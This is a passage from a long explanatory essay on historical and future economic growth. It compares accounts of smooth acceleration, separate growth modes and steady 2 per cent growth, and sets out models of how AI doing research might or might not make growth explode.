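Garfinkel therefore looked at archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not analysed before. Some of them use radiocarbon dates, on the reasoning that a century with more datable remains may have had more people. The datasets often show a burst of growth in a particular region at some point between 10,000 BCE and the start of the common era, which the archaeologists usually link to the arrival of intensive farming there. Roodman called this his favourite part of the review because it suggests that the farming revolution was a series of distinct regional accelerations.

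It is doubtful that radiocarbon dates can be used to tell the two accounts apart. People who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so the number of remains can rise without a rise in population. Christiano distrusted the dates for this reason, and Garfinkel himself gave about a one-in-three chance that they are useless for this purpose.

The genetic datasets had a more serious problem. They estimate "effective population size", a statistic that reflects genetic diversity, and a reader pointed out that it can fall while the actual population rises. If one tribe with better farming wipes out another and takes its land, the population may soon be larger but less diverse. Garfinkel agreed that these datasets probably provide no useful information about total population growth.

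He also fitted the equation g = s · y^B to the conventional population figures up to 1700. The plausible range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1, the value in Kremer's simplest model, but includes zero, which means constant growth. Giving more weight to longer intervals pushed B above zero, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5,000 BCE.

Roodman replied that rejecting B = 1 does not rule out acceleration, which only requires B to be above zero, and Garfinkel accepted this. The top of Garfinkel's range is close to Roodman's estimate of B, so the premodern figures are compatible with both no acceleration and strong acceleration.

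A calculation by Christiano shows that whether growth appears to have accelerated during the farming era depends heavily on the estimate of the world's population at the start of the common era. If the population grew fivefold between then and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. The standard figures imply that it rose only about fiftyfold over that earlier period, so growth must have sped up. But if the population at the start of the common era was higher than scholars think, and only doubled by 1500, the same rate over the earlier period gives a hundredfold rise, which is much easier to reconcile with constant growth. Christiano thinks that the estimates could easily be wrong by enough to make this difference, and he accepted that they provide almost no evidence about whether growth accelerated during the farming era.

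Estimates of the average growth rate over a whole era are much more reliable. On Hanson's figures, the economy doubled between seven and eight times during the farming era, so if the starting population was really twice as high as he assumed, the total falls by only one doubling. The evidence is weakest for the hunting era, because only two estimates cover the time before 10,000 BCE, but growth in that era must have been extremely slow on any reasonable figures. The poor data therefore weaken claims about acceleration within an era more than the claim that each era's growth was much faster than the last.

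### Simplicity, noise and the right clock

In his replies to Garfinkel, Christiano agreed about the data but drew a different conclusion. He argued that once the unreliable evidence is removed, people should return to whichever account they found more plausible beforehand, and that smooth acceleration with random variation is the simpler one. Hanson's CES version has eight adjustable numbers: a starting level and a growth rate for each of three modes, and a value of *a* for each of two transitions. Roodman's equation has four. A model with twice as many adjustable numbers should fit better even if it is wrong, so Hanson's closer fit is not by itself evidence that his model is right.

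He also suspected that people take separate modes seriously only because historians speak of an agricultural and an industrial revolution. Those names come from the traditional story of the past whose numbers Garfinkel rejected. Random growth has fast and slow periods, and someone looking back can easily mistake the fast ones for revolutions. Christiano fitted curves to simulated histories with smooth but noisy growth and found that two unrelated exponential curves joined together often matched them well.

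Garfinkel replied that simplicity is only one consideration. After reading economic history, he would find it surprising if one variable, a random term and a few fixed numbers could describe ten thousand years of such varied change. He suspects that growth within each era was mostly a mess, with a rough upper limit on its speed, and that people may be very ignorant about it. In the end he rated a single break and noisy acceleration as "at least comparably plausible".

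Roodman thought that the discussion needed a stricter standard of fit. Any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits any data if the errors can be whatever is left over. A model is testable only if it includes assumptions about how large the random errors should be and how they relate to one another. Roodman's own model includes such assumptions, and when he fitted it to data up to 1700, it implied only about a 10 per cent chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. He concluded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, but said he had seen no simple equation in which the current state of the economy produces them.

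Part of the disagreement is about how often to expect growth to change. If big accelerations are equally likely in any year, thousands of years of farming without one are strong evidence against a rising trend. They are only weak evidence if accelerations are equally likely in any doubling of output, because the farming era contained fewer than eight doublings and the industrial era has already had more than nine. Garfinkel's regression weighted each data point equally, while Christiano prefers to count doublings. Counting doublings makes sense if growth comes from people having and copying ideas, since a larger and more active economy tries more things in a year, but it makes less sense if the important changes depend on climate, political accidents or the discovery of a new continent.

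### Was the Industrial Revolution a break?

The record after 1500 is much better but still far from exact. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent. DeLong puts world population growth at 0.2 per cent a year between 1500 and 1800, 0.6 per cent in the nineteenth century, 0.9 per cent from 1900 to 1950 and 1.9 per cent from 1950 to 1975. This looks like continuous acceleration to Christiano, who considers three separate exponential curves a terrible fit for these centuries.

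Garfinkel objects that a break would not have to be instant. If industry began in one place and spread unevenly, the world total would rise gradually even though each country changed quickly. The sixteenth century was also very unusual because maize and potatoes arrived from the Americas and allowed Europe and China to feed many more people. Growth from that source would be weak evidence of how economies normally grow.

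Looking only at Britain, where industry started, is one way around the problem of uneven spread. In comments on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a 2022 post on the discussion site LessWrong that favours separate modes, one reader cited estimates that Britain grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 1476 to 1781 and by about 2 per cent a year from then until the early twentieth century. Output doubles in a little over a century at 0.6 per cent, whereas other farming societies took more than a thousand years. Britain was therefore growing very fast by farming standards long before it had factories. The defender of separate modes conceded that these figures support a smoother account, and was less confident afterwards.

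Garfinkel's best evidence for a break comes from comparing countries. In Kremer's model, a larger population produces more ideas. China had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but most of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution came from Britain. Growth rates also differ hugely among modern countries in ways that population does not explain. For much of their history, South Korea may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, something similar could have held back every country until the eighteenth century.

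Garfinkel lists several things that may have held growth back: dependence on plants and animals for energy, slow transport, mass illiteracy, missing financial and legal institutions, hostility to commerce, and the absence of organised research. Christiano answered that a long list makes a sudden break harder to explain, because one must also explain why all these things changed together. Garfinkel thinks each change may have set off the next. The economic historian Robert Allen gives such an account, in which growing trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

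Another economic historian, Anton Howes, raised a problem for both sides. An invention affects total output only in proportion to the size of the industry that uses it. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed the total, because almost everyone worked in farming. Sudden advances may therefore have been common without being visible in the figures, so we can't infer from smooth growth in total output that progress within each industry was smooth.

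The two accounts can also both be partly true. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) models very long-run growth and gives changes in property rights a major role. A smooth rule with enough randomness can also leave a lot to chance. In simulations of Roodman's fitted equation starting from 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before the year 1 about a quarter of the time. Kremer's simplest model therefore does not easily explain why industry began in Britain rather than centuries earlier in China, but this is much less of a problem for Roodman's.

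### If the ancient figures go

Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, had relied on the long record of growth in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would change if better data ruled out a steady acceleration, which would remove the basis for Roodman's extrapolation. Karnofsky expects that a good replacement would still imply a good chance of explosive growth this century, because the natural alternative is a series of growth modes, and Hanson's forecast from such a series is about as dramatic as Roodman's. The main difference is that the explosion could come somewhat later, perhaps in the twenty-second century.

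Karnofsky also keeps two other arguments. The first is that theoretical models in which machines replace human researchers and workers imply explosive growth, regardless of what happened in 5000 BCE. The second is that two great changes of pace in the past are enough to answer people who think a third would break an unbroken pattern. He accepts that both arguments would be somewhat weaker without a historical record of acceleration.

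His substitution works only in part, because Hanson's forecast relies on much of the same ancient data. Better data would probably still show large differences in average growth between eras. But the forecast also depends on the speed-ups following a pattern, and Karnofsky says there are no very strong reasons to expect one. If Garfinkel is right that the Industrial Revolution is the only change of pace that anyone can establish with confidence, there is only one example to extrapolate from, which is too few to show a pattern.

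Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations are over, but agrees that a history of jumps is no reason to expect calm. Hanson stopped at the next mode, but his reasoning could be extended. If every mode lasted nine doublings and each ran 150 times faster than the one before, the next mode would last only a few months. The infinitely many modes after it would together take less than 1 per cent as long, so output would again become infinite at a finite date.

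### What each reading predicts

If growth accelerates smoothly, the world should get some warning, because growth would rise over years or decades from about 3 per cent today through 5 and 10 per cent before becoming explosive. Christiano expects a significant chance of acceleration in each doubling of output, which currently takes about twenty years, but he does not derive a date. He summarises the historical evidence for a take-off as "maybe, maybe not". He also thinks that several decades of slower growth have made continued stagnation more likely than the basic model implies.

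Another jump would give much less warning in total world output, which could grow at a completely ordinary rate until shortly before it. Hanson expects the change to take less than five years and to end with an economy that doubles every month or faster. The sign to watch for would be a small part of the economy that had been doubling far faster than the rest for years. After 1750, for example, the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double.

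The remaining possibility is that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event. Growth might then continue at its modern rate, as the straight-line view holds. It might also fade. One of Garfinkel's readers proposed that only a limited number of transformative inventions exist, and that people found most of them in the last two centuries. Garfinkel does not think a single break is the safe assumption. He argues that even someone who was sure that growth comes in jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50 per cent, because it has already jumped twice, though this does not indicate when the next would come.

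Every further decade of growth at 2 or 3 per cent is evidence against smooth acceleration, which predicts a rising rate. It barely helps us tell whether the growth rate will jump or stay the same, since both possibilities predict steady growth until a jump begins.

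## Why growth might stay near 2 per cent a year

The main evidence for the straight-line view is that output per person in the United States has followed nearly the same straight line on a logarithmic chart for 150 years, while electricity, cars, computers and the internet changed how Americans live and work. Economists have good explanations of why growth stopped accelerating but more trouble explaining why it settled at a constant rate, and several of their explanations imply that growth will slow.

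### The American record

Charles Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, finds that a line rising by 2 per cent a year closely fits American living standards from the 1870s onward, and that extending the line has worked very well as a forecast. A similar chart in Conversable Economist's blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) shows the Great Depression and the wartime recovery, but growth still averages about 2 per cent. At that rate, income rises almost twentyfold in 150 years.

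Growth averages that start before 1870 are lower. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, fits a trend of 1.58 per cent a year to data from 1830 to 2018, and Roodman's average since 1820 is 1.7 per cent. Growth was therefore probably slower before 1870, though some of the difference may come from the data.

Steam engines, electricity, internal combustion engines, tractors and semiconductors each automated part of the economy, but none of them raised growth above its 2 per cent trend. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades may be what kept growth at that rate. If so, AI could be the latest of these technologies and only postpone a slowdown. But steady growth in the past doesn't rule out a change. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* starts from the same record and still calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would speed growth up.

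Recent American figures are weaker. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from a technology-policy institute, output per hour of work grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6 per cent a year since. After 18 years, output per hour is about 12 per cent lower than it would have been at the old rate. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth in private business fell from 1.1 per cent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 per cent in 2003–2022. Some of the slowdown could be measurement error, because output statistics probably miss much of the value of free services such as Google's. Jones answers that TFP growth slowed even more in manufacturing, usually considered the easiest sector to measure. It fell there from 1.6 per cent a year to 0.4 per cent, and was essentially zero after 2005.

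World output per person grew faster than 2 per cent a year in the 2010s, at almost 2.5 per cent on Roodman's figures, which end in 2019. This was partly because poorer countries were catching up.

### Why steady growth takes more and more researchers

The usual explanation of modern growth starts with a difference between ideas and other goods. Only one person can use a computer at a time, so a million workers need a million computers, but any number of people can use the same vaccine design at once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, and that stock depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

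In the 1990s, Jones put this into an equation:

Ȧ = δ · L · A^φ

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how much it rises in a year, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the general pace. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier by giving researchers better tools, and negative if they make new ones harder because researchers have already found the easiest ideas. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel and each researcher adds the same amount to technology every year.

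Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ · L / A^(1−φ)

If φ is exactly 1, A drops out of the equation. A fixed number of researchers then produces constant growth forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. If φ is below 1, the denominator gets larger as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep g constant, L has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ), which gives

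g = n / (1−φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With n at 1 per cent a year, technology grows by 2 per cent if φ is 0.5 and by 1 per cent if φ is zero. Hiring twice as many researchers, once, speeds up growth for a while and leaves technology permanently more advanced, but growth eventually returns to the same rate.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Growth comes from research within the economy, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only until the share of people doing research stops rising. In Kremer's model, ideas also depend on the number of people, but in the simplest version more output leads to more people, so growth accelerates. Without that feedback from output to population, the same kind of equation produces constant growth.

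### How much harder ideas have become to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of φ below 1 by measuring research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. For the whole American economy, they measured technology growth by TFP growth in each decade. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

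Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, or by 4.3 per cent a year, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or by 5.1 per cent a year.

Research productivity could appear to fall across the whole economy even if research on each product were as productive as ever, because growth may spread researchers across more and more products. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied narrow fields. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for half a century, a trend called Moore's law, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year for chips and 5 per cent for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than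 85 per cent of firms in a broader but less reliable sample.

These results depend on defining an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. An advance that adds the same absolute amount as an earlier one therefore counts for less. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Bloom and his co-authors, acknowledges that a more accurate title would ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. That is still the right question for testing the straight-line view, which requires exponential growth.

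The figures also give a rough value for φ. If research effort growing by 4.3 per cent a year produced TFP growth of about 1.3 per cent, then 1 − φ is about 3.3 and φ is about −2.3. If the number of researchers grew only in line with population, at 1 per cent a year, technology would grow by just 0.3 per cent a year.

Jones gets a similar number by dividing American growth since the 1950s into its sources.

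| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| More of the economy's resources going into research | 0.7 | Only until the share levels off |
| More education per worker | 0.5 | It has nearly stopped |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 | Only until the barriers are gone |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | Only up to a limit |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Only while the population grows |

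Several changes that have raised American output cannot go on raising it indefinitely. Investment in intellectual products rose from about 1 per cent of output in the 1930s to more than 6 per cent. Workers gained almost a year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, and each year raised their productivity by roughly 6 per cent. White men made up 94 per cent of doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 but 60 per cent in 2010, so these professions were drawing on a much larger pool of talent.

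On this account, about 85 per cent of the growth came from temporary sources that happened to add up to a steady total. Jones cautions that the individual figures are uncertain, and he lists reasons why the slowdown might take a long time to arrive. China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and many more of their people can now do frontier research. Women were still only 12 per cent of American inventors in 2020, up from 4 per cent in 1976. His model is therefore consistent with several more decades of growth near 2 per cent, but it gives no reason to expect that rate to be permanent.

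### When more output stopped producing more people

In *1960*, a Slate Star Codex blog post he labels very speculative, Scott Alexander dates the end of accelerating world economic growth to about 1960, when the doubling time of world output stopped falling. He attributes it to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries get richer. Output kept rising, but it no longer made the population grow faster. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but Alexander points out that machines can't invent things.

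The 1960 date fits the world as a whole better than it fits the leading countries. Alexander thinks Britain left the accelerating path in the second half of the nineteenth century, and American output per person was already growing at about 2 per cent a year long before 1960. The demographic transition can therefore help explain why total world output stopped accelerating, but the steady growth of American output per person needs another explanation.

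Alexander also argues that if population growth stops accelerating, the economic growth rate should stay constant. In Jones's equation, that follows for a constant population only if φ is 1. If φ is lower, growth fades unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Alexander mentions both relevant forces, the growing share of people doing research and the increasing difficulty of discovery, and expects productivity to follow population only roughly.

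Growth in American output per person did not slow as population growth fell, which might seem to count against any link between the two. A defender of Jones's model can reply that American firms use ideas from everywhere and that research and education expanded enormously over the same period. This reply is reasonable, but it again implies that growth stayed steady because several changes happened to offset one another.

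### The knife-edge objection

Roodman objects that steady growth appears in standard models only when economists assume it. Horii objects more specifically that in models that get permanent growth from a constant population, φ or an equivalent number must equal exactly 1, though no direct evidence supports that value. He quotes Jones's own description of it as "a completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns". Another economist, Jakub Growiec, proved that exponential growth always needs at least one such exact assumption, whatever form the equations take.

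How much it matters whether φ is exactly 1 depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose that the number of researchers is fixed and technology starts out growing by 2 per cent a year. After a century, growth is still 2 per cent if φ is 1, and fairly close to that if φ is 0.9 (about 1.7 per cent) or 1.1 (2.5 per cent). But if φ is 0.5, growth halves to 1 per cent, and if φ is 1.5, the formula gives infinite growth in year 100. With a fixed number of researchers, a century of roughly constant growth therefore requires φ to be close to 1 but not exactly 1. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that φ is well below 1, so growth has stayed steady only because research effort increased at about the right pace.

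Horii proposes a way for *measured* growth to stay constant without any exact assumption. Statisticians calculate real growth by comparing the quantities of goods in neighbouring years at the same prices, giving more weight to goods that take a larger share of spending, and then linking the yearly results into a chain. If a constant number of new goods appears each year, each becomes cheaper or better after its introduction, and people gradually spend less on old goods, then spending keeps moving toward goods that are still improving quickly. The weighted average growth rate can therefore stay constant even though no good's output, quality or variety grows exponentially. If this is right, measured growth could stay at 2 per cent forever, but a hundredfold rise in measured output might not mean that people were a hundred times better off in any ordinary sense.

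The length of a trend is also evidence that it will continue, even when nobody can explain it. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating chances from a run of past results, gives a rough estimate. If a trend has lasted 150 years, and nothing else is known about how often such trends break, the chance that it lasts another 100 is 151/251, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that growth will speed up or slow down, even though the calculation favours constant growth by counting the recent slowdown as part of the trend and treating every year as alike. Moore's law is another reason for caution, because chip density kept to its trend for decades only while the number of researchers kept rising.

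### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

In *Additive Growth* (2023), Thomas Philippon finds that TFP rises by about the same amount each year, and argues that it never grew exponentially. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That increase was 2.5 per cent at first, 1.25 per cent forty years later, when TFP had doubled, and 1 per cent after sixty years. On this account, economists should have expected the productivity slowdown that puzzles them.

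Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the claim more formally. (Callum Jones, of the Federal Reserve, is not the Charles Jones of the research equation.) They used American data from 1890 to 2022 to compare how well an additive model and an exponential model forecast TFP ten years ahead. They initially gave the exponential model a 90 per cent chance of being better. The evidence hardly changed those odds until about the 1970s, but by the end of the sample nearly all the probability had moved to the additive model, whose typical error was about a third smaller. The additive model also had smaller errors in 22 of 23 countries. Ireland is the exception in the paper's text, but Greece is the exception in its table of errors.

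The near-certainty applies only to a choice between these two models, and the three economists accept that they could not reject a curve in between. Philippon's earlier simulations are a better guide to the strength of the American evidence. He generated 5,000 histories of exponential growth with random variation from year to year. The additive model still outperformed the exponential one by a margin as large as the real one in about 2 per cent of them, or 4 per cent of those in which growth happened to slow. That is good but not overwhelming evidence against a constant percentage rate.

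The yearly increase in TFP is also not constant everywhere. Measured in units of American TFP in 1947, it fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan.

Callum Jones and two colleagues infer that φ is close to zero, since at zero a fixed number of researchers adds a fixed amount to TFP each year. But research effort has grown. If 23 times as many effective researchers produce about the same yearly increase in TFP, ideas have become harder to find even in absolute terms, and φ must be below zero. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't solve this puzzle. Philippon earlier pointed out that official research spending covers only part of innovation, so the true rise in effort may be smaller.

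Additive growth doesn't rule out acceleration over longer periods either. Philippon finds that the yearly increase in TFP at the technological frontier stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. With TFP in 1930 set to 1, the yearly increase went from almost nothing to about 0.001, then 0.005, then 0.042. He judged the first two dates partly by eye, using British income per person as a stand-in for TFP. He also switched from British to American data at the last step, which probably exaggerates its size. In American data alone, the yearly increase rose by a factor of about three and a half between the 1920s and 1950, which Philippon attributes to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine.

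He puts the chance of another such step at 1 per cent a year or less. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one within a century would be 63 per cent. His account therefore resembles a series of growth modes, except that growth gradually slows within each mode.

### How far the paths diverge

Other forecasters expect a slowdown for different reasons. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon predicted that the median American's disposable income would grow by only about 0.3 per cent a year between 2015 and 2040. Median income also depends on inequality and taxes, so this is not a forecast of average output. Gordon also argued that the strong productivity growth of 1996–2004 was temporary. In their paper on scientific progress, Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood raise the possibility that science itself has slowed. Bloom and colleagues' results are consistent with that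 only if research effort no longer grows fast enough to offset falling research productivity.

There are signs that growth in the number of researchers has slowed. Jones reports that growth in American research employment fell from 3.2 per cent a year in 1981–2002 to 2.1 per cent in 2002–2014, and in Japan from 3.3 to 0.5 per cent. Women in high-income countries now have about 1.7 children on average, below the level of just over two that keeps a population constant. If the number of researchers eventually shrinks, growth comes to an end. Suppose TFP is growing by 1 per cent a year when the number of researchers starts to fall by 0.5 per cent a year. TFP can then never more than triple if φ is zero, or even double if φ is −2.3.

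The next table compares the main possibilities for output per person, starting from 1. The additive rows include the further rise in output that occurs because better technology makes more machines and buildings worth having. If capital receives a third of income, output per person is roughly proportional to TFP to the power of 1.5.

| Path | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Growth rate in year 100 |
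|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 per cent | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 2% |
| Additive TFP, with output growing at 2 per cent at first | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.9% |
| Additive TFP, continuing Philippon's line from 2026 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7% |
| Constant 0.3 per cent, Charles Jones's long-run rate | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.3% |

Growth in the third row is slower from the start, because continuing Philippon's line implies that output per person grows by only about 1.3 per cent in 2026. The last row assumes that the temporary sources of growth stop immediately, which Charles Jones does not predict, so it is closer to a lower limit than a forecast.

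The first two rows differ by only 7 per cent after 25 years, and a deep recession or a revision to the statistics could hide a gap of that size. After a century, constant percentage growth leaves people twice as rich as additive growth does. After three centuries, output per person is 380 times its starting level on the first path and 11 times on the second.

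## Whether AI would make growth accelerate again

World growth stopped accelerating when higher output stopped leading to more people. AI could restore this feedback without population growth. If AI systems can do research, companies can use higher output to buy more computers to run them, and the added research produces more ideas, which raise output again. Kremer's version of this loop took generations because a human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system onto new computers as soon as it has them.

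### What machine researchers do to the equation

In Jones's equation for ideas, Ȧ = δ · L · A^φ, a fixed number of human researchers (L) keeps technology (A) growing exponentially only if φ equals 1.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes when AI does the research. Suppose AI systems are as good at research as people, and let A now measure how efficiently their software uses computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. A fixed stock of computers, C, therefore does the work of C · A researchers. Putting this in place of L gives

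Ȧ = δ · C · A^(1+φ)

and dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ · C · A^φ. The dividing line between the kinds of growth moves from φ = 1 to φ = 0.

| Who does the research | Growth rate of A | Growth fades if | Exponential if | Hyperbolic if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | δ · L · A^(φ−1) | φ is below 1 | φ = 1 | φ is above 1 |
| AI on a fixed stock of computers | δ · C · A^φ | φ is below 0 | φ = 0 | φ is above 0 |

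The condition is harder to meet if researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41 per cent, φ has to exceed 0.5. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of about −2.3 for the American economy as a whole, at which the loop would die out. But that estimate is for total factor productivity, and φ may be quite different for AI software.

So far the stock of computers is fixed. The argument gets stronger if machines can do all the work in the economy, in factories as well as laboratories. Output is then A · K, where K is the stock of machines. If the economy invests a fixed share v of its output in new machines, and wear and tear is negligible, K grows at the rate v · A. Better technology therefore raises the growth rate itself. The growing stock of machines also does more research, so technology keeps improving even if ideas get much harder to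 find. In this idealised economy, output reaches infinity at a finite date whatever the value of φ.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions of this kind in the 2017 paper that started the economic literature on the subject. They found that automation could in principle produce explosive growth. But as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their account, the sectors that are hardest to improve limit growth. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed the case for explosive growth further. Since then the dispute has mostly been about how complete the automation has to be and how soon it could happen.

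### Explosions with and without an infinity

Most of these models use a power of A, and in such models any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on that choice of formula. If each AI researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the research community's size, then Ȧ is proportional to A · log A. The growth rate then keeps rising forever, but A is finite at every date.

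This stops being a rare special case once we allow for the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work on the next one. If each round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are.

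Growth reaches a true infinity only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. In an example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and the infinite series is over in four years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit and computer speed would never become infinite.

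Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. Some ways of improving AI, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, take seconds but soon stop yielding gains. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that AI capability will grow exponentially at the pace human research allows, speed up as AI shortens generation times, settle into much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off. This looks more like Hanson's growth modes than Roodman's single curve.

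The distinction affects how to interpret data. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third, and the pattern continued, it would not reach infinity in a finite time, though people familiar with the standard models might conclude that it would. Ord also shows that without strong assumptions about the formula, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

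None of this refutes the accelerating view, which doesn't require progress to become infinite. Ord points out that if AI made its own development ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. But these results are about AI capability, and the most serious objection, which comes from economists, concerns whether total output would accelerate too.

### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that production cannot do without, and they limit output however cheap the other tasks become. According to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones illustrates them with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although the rest of the vehicle was among the most advanced machinery in the world. He also notes that a desk computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times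 more productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model of the whole economy. Output depends on many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The full version also weights the tasks by importance and multiplies the total by a general productivity term. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. When σ is 0.5, for example, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. With two tasks at 2 units each, output is 1. If one of them grows without limit while the other stays at 2, output only rises toward 2.

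People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from people to machines.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They rely partly on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which usually give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values should be higher than σ because they include the effect of automating more tasks. Spending on computers also suggests that σ is low. If computing substituted easily for everything else, its share of American business income should have risen as it got cheaper. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0.

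### How much of past growth came from automation

The same model provides a way to divide up past growth. Leaving out rounding, it says that

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's improvement at the tasks they still do with any gains that affect all tasks alike. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, while the baseline was about −0.1 per cent. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Weighted by capital's 35 per cent share of income, this gap accounts for essentially all the growth.

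Machines would have raised productivity much less if they had only improved at the tasks they already did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had improved at the same pace, the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but the remaining tasks would have limited growth.

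These numbers are fragile. Jones and Tonetti had no direct record of when firms automated each task, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, put automation's share of past growth at around half. Jones and Tonetti's paper is still marked preliminary.

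### Why free software adds so little

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now make up a share s of total costs. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. When σ is 0.5, one can think of the tasks as successive steps in a job. Removing a step that takes 2 per cent of the time leaves 98 per cent, so the economy can do 1/0.98 times as much, or about 2 per cent more. Jones and Tonetti make the same calculation for half of all labour, as a rough stand-in for everything a person can do at a computer.

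| Tasks that become free | Share of the economy | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all labour | 33% | just under 20% | 50% | 238% |

The results depend strongly on σ, and if σ reached 1 the gain would be infinite in both rows. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, unlimited thinking at no cost makes the economy less than a fifth larger. If that gain were spread over twenty years, it would add a little under one percentage point a year to growth, and then the boost would end. Until then, it could easily look like the start of a lasting acceleration.

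The calculation leaves out two large effects. It holds the amount of all other work constant, but people who no longer had to work at computers could move to other work. It also leaves out research. If thinking were free and produced better robots, chips and medicines, the other tasks would get cheaper too.

### The simulated future

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Part of output funds research, which produces new ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output funds more research. They simulate this loop first with machines continuing to improve at the pace of the whole private business sector since 1950, and then with all machines improving as fast as those of the computer industry.

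| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
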